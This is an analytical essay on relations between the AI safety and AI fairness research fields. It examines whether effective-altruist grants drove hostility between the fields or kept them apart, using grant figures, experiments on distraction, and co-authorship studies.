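Häggström works on the safety side, but his count fits the earlier record, in which attacks on fairness research are very hard to find. This does not show that safety people were more generous, because someone who has $30 million and the attention of a prime minister has little reason to ask a smaller field to be quiet. Indifference is also less likely than anger to appear in the record. The forum member who thought present harms were vastly overstated was not asking Gebru to stop working on them, but a funder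 who agreed would have given her nothing.

### Did hostility rise and fall with the grants?

The table compares the grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, with the main attacks on the safety side. The figures from 2024 onwards cover more kinds of work than the earlier figures.

| Year | AI grants | Main attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40 million | None known from fairness researchers |
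| 2018–2021 | about $40 million a year on average | Torres's essays (2021) |
| 2022 | about $72 million | Gebru's posts (January) and Wired article (November) |
| 2023 | about $46 million | Response to the pause letter; Nature editorial; Politico's reports |
| 2024 | $168 million | TESCREAL paper |
| 2025 | $351 million | No burst like that of 2023 is known |

Up to 2022, events followed the order the hostility version predicts. The grants became noticeable in 2017 and routine in 2019, and the attacks that mention donors began in 2021. The long gap is a problem for that version, though, because the biggest proportional jump of the early years, from $11 million to $40 million, came four years before Torres's first essay. A defender could reasonably say that the money needed time to produce campus groups, policy fellows and public letters for people to object to, but a claim that allows for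 any delay up to five years is difficult to refute.

After 2022, effective-altruist funding and hostility stopped moving together. The FTX Future Fund had put about $20 million into AI by the middle of 2022, and it gave nothing in 2023. Its grants and Open Philanthropy's published grants together fell from at least $92 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023, while hostility increased. Many grants run for several years, so recipients were still receiving some of the earlier money in 2023, and their spending will have fallen by less than half. Even so, the amounts give no reason to expect a sharp rise in hostility that year.

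FTX's collapse may even have made the attacks easier. It gave critics a fraud to write about, and Bankman-Fried was a much easier target than a foundation that presented itself carefully. Money would still have affected the quarrel, but through scandal rather than grants, and the effect would have been just as strong if the fund had never supported any AI research.

Public attention fits the dates of 2023 better than money does. People were using ChatGPT by the end of 2022, GPT-4 came out in March, and the two letters followed within eleven weeks. Complaints peaked immediately after the second letter. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly attributes the investment boom to ChatGPT, though some critics blame the boom on talk about extinction. The paper argues that the resulting speed of development made more people worry about extinction.

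ChatGPT cannot explain Torres's essays or anything Gebru wrote in 2022. The grants were still relevant in 2023, because Open Philanthropy had supported the Center for AI Safety, whose statement caused much of the anger. In 2019, however, the same statement would probably have annoyed only a few hundred specialists. Most plausibly, effective-altruist money funded some of the people and organisations that became prominent in 2023, and ChatGPT gave them a worldwide audience.

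### Does attention to AI risk displace attention to present harms?

The distraction charge is a factual claim, and researchers have begun to test it. *Examining Popular Arguments* splits it into two causal claims, both of which must be true for the charge to hold. The first is that talk about extinction has some effect, such as more hype or greater prominence for technology executives. The second is that this effect distracts people from addressing present harms. Either could be false. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract legislators, for example, but they might have become just as prominent without any talk of extinction.

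In an essay, Grunewald looked at five indicators after interest in AI risk surged in spring 2023: government policy, internet searches, the Twitter followers of people in AI ethics, grants, and the history of environmentalism. None shows a clear loss for AI ethics. Searches for most ethics organisations and researchers held steady or rose, and several researchers, including Whittaker and Bender, gained followers faster than before.

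Grunewald also tried to separate the effect of interest in AI risk from that of interest in AI generally. For most search topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, seemed to rise with interest in extinction, while interest in copyright seemed to fall. He thinks this is weak evidence, because the calculation assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search.

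In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after both letters, it gave $1.1 million over two years, which raised the annual rate from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford's support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 a year to about $440,000. These foundations may have made their plans before the letters, and Grunewald can't rule out that the ethics organisations would have received even more if extinction had never been discussed. But these organisations did not lose money, contrary to the simplest form of the charge.

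Häggström reads these results as a substantial net gain for AI ethics but warns that it may have other causes. He also cites a small experiment with 82 participants by D. Friedrich from the same year. People who first answered questions about AI safety were no less concerned about bias than the others, and were somewhat more willing to support policies against it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), at the University of Zurich, ran a much larger test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

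The researchers assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about extinction, another's were about immediate harms such as bias, and the third's were about the benefits of AI. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

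The headlines about extinction worked as one would expect. They raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The important question was what they did to concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
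| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points supports the distraction charge. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted for the likelihood that a few results would look striking by luck. After the adjustment, the fall just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.051, against a limit of 0.05), and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Of the six results in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained clearly significant after the adjustment, and it counts against the charge. Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

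This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but much weaker evidence about Gebru and Bordelon's complaint. They were writing about billionaires, laboratories and congressional offices, and neither had said that reading about extinction makes the public stop caring about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

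An experiment on institutions would be far harder to run, because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear about extinction risk. The closest evidence is what the large foundations did next. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to give more than $200 million to efforts on present harms. In October 2025, after two and a half years of public argument about AI risk, ten foundations committed $500 million to Humanity AI. Alarm about advanced AI may have helped persuade them.

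### Relations in 2025 and 2026

Some of the hostility has lasted. In May 2025 Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR published *The AI Con*, a book that treats predictions of doom and promises of utopia as two forms of the same hype. A 2026 study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggests that attacks like this are unusual in academic papers, where the two fields mostly ignore each other.

Some people from the two fields have also cooperated. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which a group of governments commissioned after the British summit, covers bias and privacy as well as loss of control. Its writers include Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic auditing who had said in June 2023 that a science-fiction narrative was distracting people from problems they could start working on. Stuart Russell and Ed Felten, who had spoken at the first fairness workshop in Montreal, were senior advisers.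 Putting one's name to a survey of the evidence is a smaller commitment than signing a joint demand, but people from both fields were at least willing to be named together.

Campaigners who worry about extinction also have a practical reason to talk about nearer problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. These subjects are much closer to the classic topics of fairness research than superintelligence is, and a campaigner who focuses on them will end up talking about systems that people already use.

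## Did the grants keep the two fields apart?

A donor can keep two fields apart without meaning to. Suppose a foundation pays for research on how a future machine might deceive its operators, but not on whether existing software discriminates against black job applicants. A doctoral student interested in both takes the foundation's money, goes to workshops it funds, meets people with similar grants and writes papers with them. Ten years later, the student may not know anyone who studies discrimination.

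The large grants could have kept the two fields apart even though both fields, and the first complaints, are older than the grants. Funders would have needed a rule for choosing grants that favoured one set of problems, and enough money to affect how researchers train, find jobs and meet each other. The two fields would also need to have been likely to mix without the grants, which is much harder to establish.

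### What Open Philanthropy was looking for

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy was making AI risk a major priority that year. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that somebody would develop transformative AI within 20 years, and he wanted to focus on the risks with the highest stakes, preferably ones that few other people were working on.

Two kinds of risk met that standard, misuse (for instance by an authoritarian government or a terrorist group) and accidents in which a very capable system pursued a badly specified goal. Karnofsky also described risks from the widespread use of AI, such as automation that greatly worsened inequality, but said the foundation was "tentatively less likely" to focus on these. He expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond, and thought they were less likely to become a global catastrophe and somewhat less neglected.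 He added that this ranking could easily change.

Karnofsky was referring to inequality caused by job losses. He does not mention algorithmic bias in the post, but at least two of his reasons apply to it. Biased hiring software is not a global catastrophe, and other foundations were already funding research on it. He also said, while arguing against early regulation, that AI systems "currently pose few risks and do significant good". ProPublica published "Machine Bias" the same month. A fairness researcher who read both would probably not have applied for a grant.

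Some of the separation Karnofsky describes already existed. Most of the few organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and he saw "fairly little intersection" between their staff and people with substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Open Philanthropy had made only one AI grant by the end of 2015, so its money can't have caused this gap. The gap was with machine learning in general rather than fairness research in particular. But the founders of FAT/ML came from machine learning and held their workshops at its conferences, so an AI-risk institute with few links to machine learning would have had few links to them.

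Karnofsky planned to narrow this gap. He wanted top machine learning researchers to play leading roles in work on AI risk, and he worried that his own circle was an "echo chamber". His staff had asked 35 researchers they did not know well to talk, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. About three-quarters of these were established academics or senior people at private laboratories. The staff looked for sceptics in particular, though a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical declined. Karnofsky also hoped to fund academic centres, workshops and fellowships, and he listed the transparency of machine learning among the technical problems that might matter.

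So the foundation intended to bring AI safety closer to machine learning, and had no stated plan for its relations with people who studied discrimination. Its grants could still have drawn talent away from fairness research, but only if the students they attracted would otherwise have worked on fairness.

### Separate training, shared conferences

The money helped build a separate route into AI safety. An early grant provided about $159,000 for two researchers' degrees. Its description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*, presents it as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". In effective-altruist circles, "value-aligned" usually means sharing the movement's values. If the foundation meant it that way, it was choosing these students partly for their outlook. In April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended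 $1.8 million over two years for events, outreach and other programmes to build and coordinate AI safety research and governance, according to its *FAR AI — AI Field Building*.

*The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports a 2023 survey in which 329 people named their main influences. A quarter named a university group, 20 percent named the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and 12 percent named effective-altruist conferences. Effective-altruist donors pay for much of this activity, so the answers fit Jacob Metcalf's description of a recruiting funnel. But 11 percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing, much of which is older than the grants. The figures also do not show what any of these people would have done otherwise.

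According to Campos and Schiff, donors took a separate route because people began working on AI risk before universities took up the subject, so there were no degree programmes or departments to rely on. Donors instead paid for online courses, forums where researchers could share work without formal peer review, and training programmes whose leaders often came from outside academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. Such a system would distance AI safety from academic research in general, not only from fairness research.

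The history of conferences fits the separation version less well. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) noted that AI safety still had no independent conference. Its workshops and panels took place at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, all large AI conferences. FAT/ML had also met at NeurIPS and ICML, but the fairness researchers set up their own conference in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to AI safety when they collected papers in 2025, so they had to search the publications of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

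The most important separate meeting place was therefore on the ethics side, and its listed founding sponsors do not include effective altruists. Meeting there let fairness researchers work with lawyers and sociologists, but it also meant they spent less time at the venues where safety researchers held their workshops.

### Grants and people that crossed the line

In November 2016, six months after Karnofsky's post, the foundation awarded $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends civil liberties online. Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016) lists the grant under risks from advanced AI. The grant was for preliminary work, led by EFF's chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, on policy questions about progress in AI.

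This seems to connect the two fields, because EFF's usual concerns, such as surveillance, are close to those of AI ethics. According to Coefficient Giving's *Dr. Peter Eckersley, Chief Computer Scientist, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2015), the first conversation ranged from government surveillance and autonomous weapons to human-level AI and computer emulations of brains.

By the following May, the discussion had narrowed. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) covers how to stop spies from stealing a powerful AI program, whether something like a constitution could restrain the owners of such programs, and why so few people were doing safety research. One suggested reason for the shortage was a lack of well-funded fellowships and professorships. The conversation does not cover bias, and it mentions Ed Felten, who had spoken at the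 first fairness workshop, as someone to ask about national security. EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" and was willing to explore some issues on contract.

On 20 June 2017, Eckersley launched a project to measure progress in AI. He explained in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that it split the field into smaller problems, such as playing games, understanding written text and writing computer programs, and tracked results on each. EFF wanted to separate real progress from hype and find out which problems remained exceptionally hard. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* that EFF was ultimately interested in what the data implied about AI's likely effects, but would begin by gathering the data. That November, Stanford News (2017) listed EFF among the suppliers of data for the first AI Index, a report on the state of the technology.

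The project has the same leader and subject as the grant and started seven months after it, so the grant very probably paid for some of the work. Anyone could use the results, including people in AI ethics. But a chart of how well computers read is more useful for predicting when AI will become powerful than for finding out whom it treats unfairly.

Other donors supported EFF's work on more immediate problems. The MacArthur Foundation gave it $900,000 over three years, also in 2016, for its general defence of civil liberties. MacArthur also supported a workshop on how to use lawsuits in California to give the public more say when government agencies buy AI systems. EFF worked on both kinds of problem, but different donors funded each, roughly as the rest of this history would suggest.

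The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge mixed the fields more thoroughly. It is named after the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity that is not an effective-altruist institution. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund also supported the centre, and Stephen Cave and Jess Whittlestone worked there when they helped write papers on joining near-term and long-term concerns. This is some evidence for the separation version, because the fields mixed where a donor did not require work on the highest-stakes problems. However, Whittlestone's co-author Carina Prunkl worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded.

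Open Philanthropy's fellowship for doctoral students is better evidence against the separation version. It favoured students interested in long-term effects, yet the 2019 class included Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, who had written *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) with three others, including Moritz Hardt, a founder of the Montreal workshop. The paper showed that a lending rule meant to help a disadvantaged group can harm it over time, because borrowers who cannot repay their loans end up with worse credit scores.

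Another fellow from that class, Pratyusha Kalluri, argued in Nature in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power, not whether it is good or fair. That is much closer to the AI Now Institute's position than to Karnofsky's. Aidan Gomez, the Cohere executive who complained in 2023 about talk of extinction, was also in the class. The fellowship evidently neither excluded people who had worked on fairness nor made its recipients agree with the funder. But these are only a few people, and the foundation may have chosen them for technical ability, whatever their subject.

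### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller have made the most detailed measurement of the distance between the fields. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences covered AI in general, five covered language research, and three specialised in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model remove papers that only happened to use one of the terms. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people.

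Each paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. A paper counts as pure safety only if it scores 1, and as pure ethics only if it scores 0. Authors are scored the same way, using all their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
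| Authors with at least two papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

The main result is that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one field. The rate is 73.5 percent among collaborations that involve a safety researcher and 68.2 percent among those that involve an ethics researcher. The overall rate is higher than both because a collaboration between the fields lowers each field's rate but is counted only once in the total. The three rates imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 are between two safety researchers, 36 are between two ethics researchers, and 17 are between the fields. If these researchers chose partners without regard to field, about 49 would be between the fields.

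That is a large difference, but the calculation apparently leaves out mixed authors, who are more than half of the people with at least two papers, since Roytburg and Miller describe the result as being about authors who work exclusively on one side. The figure therefore shows that specialists mostly work with specialists of the same kind, not that four-fifths of everyone's collaborations stay within one field. The mixed label also needs care, because an author can get it from one paper that mentions both robustness and fairness.

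A small group of well-connected authors links the two sides. The top 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, appear on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller see this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the top 1 percent still appeared on 52.9 percent of the chains. Most of the concentration arises simply because some researchers have a great many co-authors.

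In another of their tests, which is more convincing, 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels are random. The fields are further apart than they would be by chance, though by less than you would expect from the word "schism".

Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, departments and "funding streams" for the divide, but their data do not include funding sources. The study also starts too late to show whether researchers in the two fields worked together more before the grants. And its safety papers will include many by people who protect software from attackers and have never applied to an effective-altruist donor. If those people also rarely write with fairness researchers, something other than the grants must be keeping them apart. Differences in training are an obvious possibility, since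 engineers and legal scholars seldom write papers together on any subject.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar the two fields' papers were in each year, which is more informative than a single average. They converted the title and abstract of each paper in their sample into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. The similarity has increased, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. Open Philanthropy's AI grants grew severalfold over the same period. If the grants did push the research apart, something else must have outweighed their effect.

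That force may have been the chatbots that both fields now study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike. People can also write similar abstracts without any contact with each other. For example, both fields study how to explain what an AI system does, but an ethics researcher is more likely to ask whether a rejected loan applicant can use the explanation, while a safety researcher tries to work out what is happening inside the model.

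### How the safety community formed

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies the people in AI safety rather than their co-authorships, and examines four activities that hold the community together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one community with its own values and its own ways of deciding what is true. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which summarises their findings, mentions close-knit networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on reputation, and the risk that everyone will come to think alike.

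Ahmed told Hendrix about repeatedly meeting these people at AI events while a graduate student at Berkeley, and noticing that they were already "a tightly clustered community". The study began in 2022 because the FTX money seemed likely to increase their influence. On this account, the community was close-knit before the money made it bigger and better known. That is a weaker claim than saying the grants kept the two fields apart, though a larger community may also find it easier to do without outsiders.

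Ahmed also found that the money reached people outside the community. The FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on research instead of teaching. The professors thought of it as just another grant and didn't look into the donor's aims. Ahmed says that she and colleagues also saw people on the forums advise each other not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. If that was common, anyone tracing the effects of the money will classify some funded projects as unfunded and so underestimate those effects.

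By design, the study does not examine AI ethics in depth, so it cannot show that safety researchers are unusually insular. Fairness researchers also have their own conference, vocabulary and small group of foundations. Someone who spent a year at FAccT meetings asking the same questions might describe fairness researchers in a similar way.

### What comparison would isolate the grants?

The most useful comparison would be between people who received a grant and people who nearly did. If Open Philanthropy kept its rankings of applicants for its first fellowship class, a researcher could count how often the seven fellows and the top rejected applicants wrote with fairness researchers or presented at FAccT over the next five years. The two groups would have started with similar interests and abilities, so a lasting difference would be a reasonable estimate of the fellowship's effect. One class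 is far too small a sample, and even five classes might be too few. Including the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round could enlarge it.

A larger study could extend Roytburg and Miller's count back to about 2010 and add the source of each author's funding. It might find, for example, that the share of grant recipients' collaborations that crossed into ethics fell 4 percentage points, from 12 percent before the grants to 8 percent afterwards, while the share for safety researchers who never received a grant fell 1 point, from 10 percent to 9. The 1-point decline common to both groups may come from something else, such as the fairness researchers' move to their own conference, so the grants might explain the other 3 points. Even that explanation would be doubtful if the recipients were already drifting away from ethics before they got the money, because a funder that selects for interest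 in extreme risks will tend to choose such people.

The collapse of FTX allows a comparison with less of this problem. Some of the Future Fund's recipients had their money by November 2022, while others had been promised money that never came. Whether a project was paid in time probably depended more on when it applied than on what its researchers thought of fairness research. If the paid group has since had less contact with AI ethics than the unpaid group, the money is a likely reason. However, the sample would be small, and some of the unpaid group will have found another effective-altruist donor within months.
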